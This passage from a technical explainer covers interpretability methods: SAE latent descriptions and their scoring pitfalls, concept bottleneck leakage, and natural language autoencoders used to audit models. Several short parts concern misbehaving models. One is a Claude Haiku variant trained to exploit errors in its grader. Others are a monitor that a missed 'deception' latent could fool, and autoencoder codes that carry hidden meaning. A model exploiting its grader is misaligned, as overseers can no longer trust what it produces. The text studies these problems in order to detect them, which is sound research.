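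Hedging is a more basic problem, because the smallest group in a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a very narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make them cancel. In an artificial case with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs that gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one had better scores on several measures than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But different features need different weights, so no single setting removes both problems for all of them.

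### Checking whether a concept is absent

A concept can be present even when its latent is inactive. A monitoring system that relied on a single "deception" latent, for example, could miss a kind of deception that has its own latent. Turning a latent off does not reliably remove its concept either. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter Gemma gave for a word by turning off the correct letter's latent and turning on another's. This worked completely for some words and not at all for others, as one would expect if other latents had absorbed the letter in some of them.

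A better check is to train a probe for the concept on the activations, then measure the component along the probe's direction in both the activation and the reconstruction. On "short", the S component is 1 in both although the S latent is at 0, so other latents must be supplying it, and measuring each latent's contribution along the probe's direction shows which ones. If the component is present in the activation but not in the reconstruction, the SAE has lost it. If it is in neither, the model may still represent the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The check also requires labeled examples, so it works only for concepts someone has already thought to look for.

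## How the kept features are given meanings

Training an SAE gives each latent a direction and a rule for when it is active, but no description of what it represents. A language model usually writes a short description afterward, based on passages where the latent was active. Researchers call this automated interpretation. The description can be wrong even when the latent is a good one, or it can sound right but cover only a small part of what the latent responds to.

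### The procedure for one latent

Suppose a researcher notices a latent that is active on "raining" in the storm sentence and wants to know what it means. A thorough investigation has five steps:

1. Collect passages from across the latent's whole range of activation, along with passages on which it is inactive. They show how the latent behaves on that kind of text, but it may behave differently on other kinds.
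2. Propose a description that fits the passages, such as "words for rain". This is only a hypothesis, since many descriptions fit the same passages.
3. Test the description on new passages, including near misses such as "a shower of sparks". Success shows that a reader can predict when the latent is active, but not that the latent affects the model's output.
4. Work out which next tokens the latent's direction favors. This suggests an effect, but the quickest calculation ignores whatever later layers do with the direction.
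5. Remove or strengthen the latent and compare the model's outputs. This shows what the latent causes on those inputs and at that strength, which may be a strength it never reaches on ordinary text.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated most of this procedure. They ran models on 10 million tokens of web text and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe each latent from 40 passages with the active tokens marked. Each passage had only 32 tokens, so the descriptions probably miss latents that respond to longer contexts. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents were never active on the web sample, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

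### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

In detection, a language model called the scorer uses a latent's description to classify passages as active or inactive. McDougall and colleagues used a similar yes-or-no test. Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range.

Suppose the rain latent also responds, more weakly, to tears and dripping taps. With the description "words for rain", a scorer might give these invented answers:

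| Passages | Number | Judged active | Judged inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly active | 20 | 19 hits | 1 miss |
| Moderately active | 40 | 17 hits | 23 misses |
| Weakly active | 40 | 4 hits | 36 misses |
| Inactive | 100 | 2 false alarms | 98 correct rejections |

Of the 42 passages the scorer judges active, 40 are, so precision is 95%. The description leads the scorer to miss 60 of the 100 passages where the latent is active, so recall is 40%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones, or (40% + 98%)/2 = 69%.

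The high precision depends on the test having as many active passages as inactive ones. If the latent is active on one passage in 1,000, a million passages include 1,000 active ones. The same scorer would find 400 of them but also wrongly select 2% of the other 999,000, or 19,980, so its precision would fall to 2%.

Fuzzing tests whether the description picks out the right tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. A description that gives the right word but leaves out its context can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection.

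In simulation, the older method, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent responds to each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values, so it ignores their scale. If the true values are 0, 0, 5 and 0, predicting 0, 0, 8 and 0 gives a perfect score. Across 81 latents, people's ratings agreed best with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Simulation also cost at least five times as much as the others.

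### High scores without reading the description

Some tests of feature descriptions can be passed without reading the descriptions, because of how researchers built the tests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for an SAE on GPT-2 small. Inactive passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. On 500 other latents, a similar rule that wasn't given that number scored 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

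Simulation has a similar weakness. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long and usually centered on the latent's strongest activation, so always guessing the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.732.

The language models may not have used these shortcuts. When Chen removed the clues from the marks, the one stored scorer tested this way scored the same. But a score of 84% is weak evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can do better. A useful control is to repeat the test with shuffled descriptions. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer's simulations had an average correlation with the true values of 0.331 when it was given the right descriptions and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones.

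The detection test in *SAEBench* does not mark tokens, so counting marks cannot help. Even a fair test has limits, because SAEs with random directions can also get high interpretation scores.

### Strong examples and weak activations

Many descriptions come only from the passages on which a latent is most active. For the rain latent, those passages might all mention heavy rain, while tears and dripping taps appear only among the weaker activations. A test that also uses only strong examples won't reveal that the description misses these weaker cases. In the table, recall on the strongest 20 passages is 95%, so testing with only those as the active examples would give a balanced accuracy of 96.5% instead of 69%.

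Paulo and colleagues found this pattern in real latents. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were more concise and better at ruling out inactive passages, but their accuracy dropped faster as activations became weaker. Sampling examples from the whole range of activation strengths made this drop smaller, though it sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful. Weak activations may also be harder to describe because some are noise.

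*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the whole range of a latent's activations both to write its description and to test it. Documents are sorted into bins by the latent's highest activation, with a separate bin for documents where the latent is inactive. One language model call writes a description from a sample of every bin, and another uses the description to predict which bin new documents belong to. A description that fits only the strongest examples should therefore score poorly on the rest.

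The opposite failure occurs when a passage fits the description but the latent is inactive. The description may be too broad, or the latent may be unreliable, for instance because of absorption. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these explanations by testing latents without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write 10 similar ones, and measured how many of the new passages activated the latent.

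Of 1,347 latents with interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new passages were good imitations even when they failed to activate the latent. People judged 79% of a sample of these failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it. So about 6% of these apparently clear latents were unreliable. The true share could be higher, because the study excluded latents that often stopped responding when their own passages were shortened.

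### Averages that hide frequent latents

Researchers often judge a whole SAE by averaging the interpretation scores of its latents. This gives a latent that is active once in a million tokens as much weight as one that is active on every other token. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score s by p, the share of tokens on which it is active:

weighted score = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …) / (p₁ + p₂ + …).

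Their extreme example is an SAE in which most latents detect specific bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, while a few others do all the remaining reconstruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an SAE has 16,384 latents for a 2,304-dimensional activation. 14,080 of them each detect one bigram, are active on one token in 100,000 and score 1. The other 2,304 are active on every token and score 0 because nobody can interpret them. The ordinary average is 86%, but the weighted score is below 0.01%. Even without the weighted score, researchers could spot the problem from an L0 above 2,300, but a few frequent, uninterpretable latents would be harder to notice.

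The weighting also changed the results for real SAEs. Ordinary averages showed no clear pattern across SAE types and sparsity levels, but weighted scores fell as L0 rose for nearly all SAE types.

Smith and colleagues then trained JumpReLU SAEs with an extra penalty on very frequent latents. The penalty removed most of them and tended to raise the weighted score, but it made reconstruction slightly worse. The researchers warn that the penalty may just split an uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are no clearer. Some frequent latents also reflect real dense structure in the model, so an SAE with a higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

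### Replacing the encoder with descriptions

If descriptions captured everything about when latents are active, a language model could use them to replace the encoder. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, tried this with an SAE on Gemma 2 9B that had about 131,000 latents, of which about 50 were active on a typical token. Llama 3.1 8B predicted whether a latent was active on the last token of a short text, given the text and the latent's description.

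It identified 42% of the active latents with descriptions based on the whole activation range, and 34% with descriptions based on the strongest examples. It found strongly active latents more often, which limits the effect of the misses because the strongest latents matter most to the model's predictions.

False alarms were a bigger problem. The scorer rejected about 90% of inactive latents, but with 131,000 latents, the remaining 10% amounts to about 13,000 false alarms, compared with 50 latents that are really active. EleutherAI estimates that a usable replacement would have to reject at least 99.9% of inactive latents. The scorer also did poorly when it was told that a latent was active and asked to rate its activation from 0 to 9. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with the true values. In preliminary tests, replacing the whole encoder with descriptions almost completely destroyed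 the model's performance.

These numbers overstate how much the descriptions lose, because the scorer can misapply a good description. Using a larger scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, raised the share of active latents identified to only 44%. Giving the smaller scorer each description's fuzzing score raised it to 58% with the same descriptions, so part of the loss came from the scorer lacking information about which descriptions were reliable.

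### Newer ways to write descriptions

A language model that summarizes examples only once cannot correct a wrong description. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that proposes a description, writes 12 passages that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, and revises the description after seeing the results. For one latent, the initial description mentioned technology and troubleshooting, but the revised versions identified informal French.

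After up to four rounds of revision, a revised description ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence that revision improves descriptions than it seems, because several revisions competed with one original. If five descriptions were equally good and four of them were revisions, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

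*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write better descriptions. The model receives a latent's direction and proposes several descriptions. Another model writes texts to match each one, and the latent's activation on those texts shows which descriptions work. Training then favors the successful descriptions over plausible ones that fail.

For two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the share of such texts that activated the latent was:

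| Source of description | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 21% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 49% |
| *SAEExplainer* | 46% | 55% |

For one latent, the default description mentioned web development, and a text written from it did not activate the latent at all. The new description specified the Dart programming language, and its text activated the latent strongly. However, this test does not measure recall, so "heavy rain at night" could pass perfectly for a latent that responds to all rain. Training also rewards the highest activation that any text produces, which does little to encourage descriptions of weak activations.

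Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also trained models to describe a latent from its direction, without collecting example passages for each new latent. Their largest model agreed with Neuronpedia's description for 52% of latents in one test set and 56% in a more strictly selected one. Agreement rose to 80.5% for latents near the start of the dictionary, which Matryoshka training prioritizes. Smaller models and later layers did much worse. Neuronpedia's descriptions can be wrong, so these percentages don't directly measure accuracy.

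*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features in a structured language for patterns instead of free text. These descriptions were about as accurate as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent.

### What triggers a latent and what it causes

Even a perfect account of when a latent is active may not explain its effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that is active mainly on sentences about business competition. Strengthening it makes the model write about war. Together, the inputs and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

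Two methods describe a latent by its effect on the model's output. The first, known as the logit lens, multiplies the latent's direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it favors. The second strengthens the latent and records which token scores change most. In one test of these descriptions, a language model used a description to choose which of three sets of generated text came from strengthening the latent, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream, it chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating inputs and 56.5% of the time with descriptions based on the logit lens. Input-based descriptions were better at predicting what activates a latent, and combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall.

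The difference matters for steering, which means strengthening a latent while the model writes in order to change its output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared two latents using the opening "She saw a". One, from layer 8 of the model, was active on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. The other, from layer 22, made the word "hair" more likely in the output. At the right strength, it led the model to write about a girl with "her hair a mess", but at too high a strength, the model repeated "hair".

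To find latents that affect the model's output, they strengthened each latent once on a neutral prompt and checked whether the tokens favored by its direction became more likely. They also tested whether those same tokens activated the latent. Few latents scored high on both tests. The favored tokens mostly matched what activated the latent in early layers and what the latent made more likely in late layers.

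Keeping only latents with high output scores raised the steering score on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to AxBench's earlier SAE results, which were lower than the scores of their own SAEs before filtering. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07.

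A latent's correlation with an answer is also a poor guide to its effect. If two latents are always active together, both correlate equally with the answer, even if later layers use only one. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. In an example they selected after their main analysis, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability of completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

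The model's gradient gives the change in output for a very small change in the activation, so it can be used to estimate the effect of removing a latent. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether removal would raise or lower the answer's score in 91% to 97% of the cases where it had any effect. Linear probes were right in only 17% to 35%, probably in part because they used only the last token and so predicted no change for latents active elsewhere. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that activation statistics alone did not select the best latents for steering.

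### Examining the error on a single input

Descriptions of latents cannot explain what the code lost. To investigate the loss at "dogs" in the storm sentence, a researcher can first measure the size of the error by calculating the FVU for this token alone, which allows comparison with other tokens. If it is 0.3 here but usually 0.15 for "dogs" at similar positions in other texts, the SAE has missed more than usual. To see whether this affects the model's output, the researcher can apply the substitution test to this token alone.

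The same probe check that reveals absorbed concepts can also show how much of a concept is in the error. For a linear probe with direction w, the scores on the reconstruction x̂ and the error r add up to the score on the activation x, apart from the probe's constant term:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · r.

If a probe for figurative language scores 4 on the activation at "dogs" and 1 on its reconstruction, the error accounts for the other 3.

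The SAE may still have a latent for figurative language, since shrinkage could also leave part of a known feature in the error. Training one new probe on reconstructions and another on errors, using many labeled texts, helps distinguish these cases. If the reconstruction probe works as well as a probe on full activations, the concept is still readable from what the SAE kept. The test should include unfamiliar kinds of text, because the probes for harmful requests lost much more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

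Comparing similar inputs can reveal a loss that nobody has a probe for. For example, a researcher could compare a sentence that uses "cats & dogs" as an idiom with one in which it means the animals, such as "The shelter was so full, it was taking in cats & dogs all night". If the codes at "dogs" are almost the same in both sentences but the reconstruction errors differ, the error may contain the distinction between the idiom and the animals. The two sentences also differ in other ways, so the researcher needs to look for a difference that recurs across many such pairs.

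The last check is to keep the storm sentence's reconstruction at "dogs" but add the error from the shelter sentence. If the model's predictions consistently shift toward animals across many sentence pairs, the error contains one or more features that later layers use to tell the meanings apart.

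## Bottlenecks made of named concepts or plain language

An SAE's latents have no names until someone labels them. Two other kinds of bottleneck avoid this step because people can read their codes directly. In a concept bottleneck model, the code is a list of scores for named concepts, and the model predicts its answer from those scores alone. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is a short text describing an activation, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that text. However, a word in either kind of code may carry information that has little to do with its ordinary meaning.

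### Predicting from named concepts

Researchers had built classifiers of this kind by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. One model classified photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color. Another graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs.

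The model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into concept scores, and the second, f, turns the scores into an answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). There are three ways to train them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, separately.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimizing a weighted sum of the errors on the concepts and on the answer.

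| Model | Birds misidentified | X-ray grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck didn't reduce performance on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by a few percentage points. It also lets a user correct the model. If the model mistakes an artifact for a bone spur, a radiologist can change the bone spur score and see how the grade changes. In simulations, such corrections improved accuracy substantially.

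### When the list of concepts is incomplete

The bird classifier did well partly because its list of concepts was long. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that an independently trained model with only 22 attributes identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A list of concepts C is complete for an answer Y if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that someone who knows the concepts would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the input X. Complete lists are rare because concept labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need.

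Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, use a small example with three independent concepts, each true half the time. The answer is "yes" if at least two are true. Suppose the list leaves out the third:

| First two concepts | Share of inputs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 25% | Yes |
| One true | 50% | Depends on the third |
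| Both false | 25% | No |

A classifier given only the first two concepts has to guess on half of the inputs, so it is right 75% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.875. An ordinary network given the true labels for those two concepts scored exactly 0.875. But a jointly trained concept bottleneck model with the same two concepts scored 0.999, so information about the third concept must have been getting through the bottleneck.

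### How a score carries more than its name

Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Suppose "black wings" scores 0.95 on crows and 0.85 on blackbirds. Both scores mean "yes", but f can learn to tell the species apart by the difference. Researchers call this leakage. In the three-concept model, each of the two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the concepts were independent. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because g computes the score from the whole input, not from the concept's label.

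Joint training encourages leakage, since g can reduce f's errors by passing on extra information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even when g was trained without reference to the task. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so they could not help predict whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network predicted this from g's scores with 69% accuracy. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance was correlated with the image's position along the main direction in which the images varied. That position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

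Adding an unnamed unit to hold the missing concept did not help. In the three-concept example, the extra unit did not consistently learn the third concept, and it sometimes contained information about the other two.

### Measuring and limiting leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines one measure of leakage as how far the model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy with the true concepts. In the digit example, this is 69% − 50% = 19 percentage points. A model that leaks but is otherwise inaccurate can still score zero.

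*CBM-Bench* (2026) instead compares the information in each predicted concept ĉ with that in its true value c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before the concepts are known. If H(y) is 1 bit, and the true concept gives 0.2 bits of information about the answer while the score gives 0.3, the leakage is 0.1. Low leakage is not always good. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs had a leakage of only 0.0017, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others, because it predicted the answer from the image and relied little on its concepts.

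A more direct test is to retrain the model with each image's concept labels replaced by another image's. The concepts then contain no information about the image, so accuracy should fall to chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test to its own design, which showed no sign of leakage, and to a label-free design, which leaked strongly because its last layer could recover the class from the exact concept scores.

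The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on one artificial dataset, rounding reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 48.6%, so nearly all the useful information had been in the exact values. But a long list of yes-or-no answers can also describe an input in detail, so rounding doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

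Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having, because a model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot be accurate without it. But a user who corrects a concept score also erases any extra information it carried. The proposed remedy penalizes wrong answers when all the concept scores are set to their true values, so the model has to store the extra information where corrections do not overwrite it. With this penalty, a bird classifier with 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the strict version, and it responded well to corrections.

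Such a model seems only partly interpretable. For each species, about 4.3 of its five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the strict model, nearly the same overlap as between two strict models. But the extra 26 percentage points presumably come from information outside the 22 concepts, so large weights on those concepts do not explain them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, it cannot fully explain a strict model's predictions either. This seems true of why the bird belongs to a species, but not of why the model chose that species, because a strict model without leakage bases its answer on the 22 concepts even when it is wrong.

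### Describing an activation in text

A concept list has to exist before training. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no fixed list, because its code can be any short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study, which they call the target model. One training step works as follows:

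1. The target model processes a text. The researchers take the activation at one token, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target model, receives this vector in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, receives only the description and outputs a vector.
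4. The squared distance between the two vectors is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small error.

Because of the scaling in step 1, the length of the activation is lost before the verbalizer receives it.

This procedure doesn't require the text to be readable. Without initial training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to what it produced after this initial training.

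The warm start alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still lost 20% to 40% of the variance. These figures are not directly comparable with those for SAEs trained on activations of varying length.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. The NLAs for three Claude models scored higher on all five as their reconstruction improved, though some gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. It had the lowest explained variance of the three but the best results on four of the five tests, so explained variance is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

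They also edited descriptions to see whether the changes would affect the target model. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of this line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house", as intended.

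In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. The researchers see this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest that adding the vector may instead work like a new instruction in the prompt, which the model follows. If so, the edit shows that the activation affects the answer, but not that it represents a belief.

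The method has also led to findings that people could check. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

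### Details that the text invents

Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For the carrot poem, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several neighboring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although reconstruction kept improving. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

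False claims can survive training because the reconstructor can use a description whether or not it is true. Suppose the warm start had taught the verbalizer to end every description with the same irrelevant sentence. Training would push toward removing that sentence, because it takes up limited space and gives the reconstructor no information, although the penalty for departing from the warm start would push toward keeping it. But a false claim that varies with the activation can carry information. If the verbalizer writes "dogs" whenever the text is about cats, the reconstructor can learn to output the vector for cats, so training puts no pressure on the verbalizer to correct the word.

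Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. A library's shelf mark identifies a book perfectly but contains no information about its plot. Good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation.

### Testing claims one at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests whether reconstruction depends on individual claims by replacing a single claim in a description with a false one and measuring whether the reconstruction gets worse. For a public NLA on Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a clear difference. Reconstruction was still good after paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were hidden, so it seems to depend on the description's general subject.

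The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, reconstruction revealed a topic only 28% of the time when that topic was known to be in the activation. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%, which is still low. Probes also did poorly at recovering specific facts from these activations. Many of the details were therefore probably never in the activation, and the verbalizer filled them in.

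Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial settings where the correct description was always known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it.

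Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, which they interpret as little evidence of such codes. These tests can detect information hidden in the choice or order of words, but they would miss a code in which "dog" stands for "cat", because the translated description would still say "dog".

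As a remedy, Dingeto trains the target model itself so that a linear probe can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial settings, newly trained NLAs then described those facts correctly almost every time. On the language model Pythia 160M, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without the extra training. But an independent probe could usually separate the true claims from the false ones (AUC 0.96). The remedy covers only facts chosen in advance, and it changes the model under study.

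### Useful information that fades during training

The text can also lose useful information as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3 8B and tested them at intervals. All test scores rose sharply over the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and which technique the model might have used on a math problem.

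They suggest three reasons why a description might lack useful information:

- The activation may not contain it. Scores for guessing a blogger's age, or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, hardly changed after the first 100 steps or with better training methods.
- The activation may contain it, but training may not reward mentioning it. This could explain the decline for book periods and math, if other details reduced the reconstruction error more.
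- Training may reward it, but the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. Scores for revealing a secret word, or a concept that the researchers had added to the activations, kept rising for most of training.

If the second explanation is right, a description of at most 150 tokens can omit a property with little variance, as a linear autoencoder's code can, even if that property matters to an auditor. The three explanations remain hypotheses because the experiments did not separately measure how much of this information the activations contained.

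Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones, using a language model to check each description against the text and sampled continuations. Applying this reward in a final phase of 50 steps made claims about the text substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the descriptions mentioned added concepts less often. When the reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language program at Cornell, the ordinary NLA invented a student organization at Berkeley and a club at Loyola Chicago. The NLA rewarded throughout training wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is accurate but much less informative.

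The reward depended only on claims that the judge could check, so claims about the model's own reasoning, which are often why people use an NLA, did not affect it.

### Do the descriptions just restate the input?

A verbalizer might guess the surrounding text and describe that. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this concern about earlier methods of describing activations. A description that contains only what anyone could learn from the input is no more useful to researchers than the input itself.

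Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed some copying but point out that a verbalizer cannot copy a whole text, because the descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the texts are longer. However, the verbalizer may not need to copy much. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description, and it reached an explained variance of 0.64.

Better evidence comes from testing for information that is absent from the input. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", without ever saying it. All versions of a model received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. The descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the prompt tokens, and another version's word at no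 more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) similarly recovered most secret words by describing the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models.

These results show that descriptions can reveal more than the input contains, at least when fine-tuning has made one word prominent, but not that an ordinary claim about a model's reasoning is equally well supported.

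### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

An SAE's feature labels are separate from its code, so a wrong label does not affect the reconstruction. In an NLA, the description is the code, so changing a word can change the reconstruction. The reconstructor may also use a word differently from how a reader understands it. A concept bottleneck model is trained with labels for each concept, so a score usually agrees with its name, but the exact value can carry other information.

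An SAE is also less able to add information that isn't in the activations, because its encoder is a simple function, while a verbalizer is a whole language model with its own knowledge. That extra power may help the verbalizer read information that is stored nonlinearly, which an SAE can miss.

An SAE's dictionary, on the other hand, limits what it can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. They trained both tools only on general text. The SAE had latents for individual habits but apparently none for their common cause. According to Anthropic, automated auditors found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model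 under investigation, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation. This is mainly a problem for researchers who want to know what one activation contains, and matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned.

NLAs are also much slower, since they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation. Describing only selected tokens saves time. On three of four datasets, Torrielli and colleagues described only 5% of the tokens and kept about 96% of the success rate they got from describing all of them.

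Both tools leave a reconstruction error, so some of the checks for SAEs also work for NLAs. Suppose the description at "dogs" in the storm sentence includes "heavy rain". A researcher can replace that phrase with "bright sunshine" and see whether a separately trained reconstructor produces a worse match to the original activation. If it does, the activation probably contains something about rain. A probe for rain can check this without using the description, and removing the probe's direction from the activation shows whether the model uses that information.

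## Whether the features reflect real structure in the model

A researcher who calls a latent a "real feature" could mean one of three things. The latent may be readable, so that a person can describe when it is active. It may be useful for a task, such as finding mistakes in a dataset. Or it may be a unit that the model computes with, so that later layers respond to it as one thing.

Suppose a model stores "rain" and "large amount" as separate properties, and later layers use them separately. An SAE may still learn a single "heavy rain" latent, because the two properties often occur together. People could describe this latent accurately and use it to sort weather reports, but it would not match any single property that the model uses.

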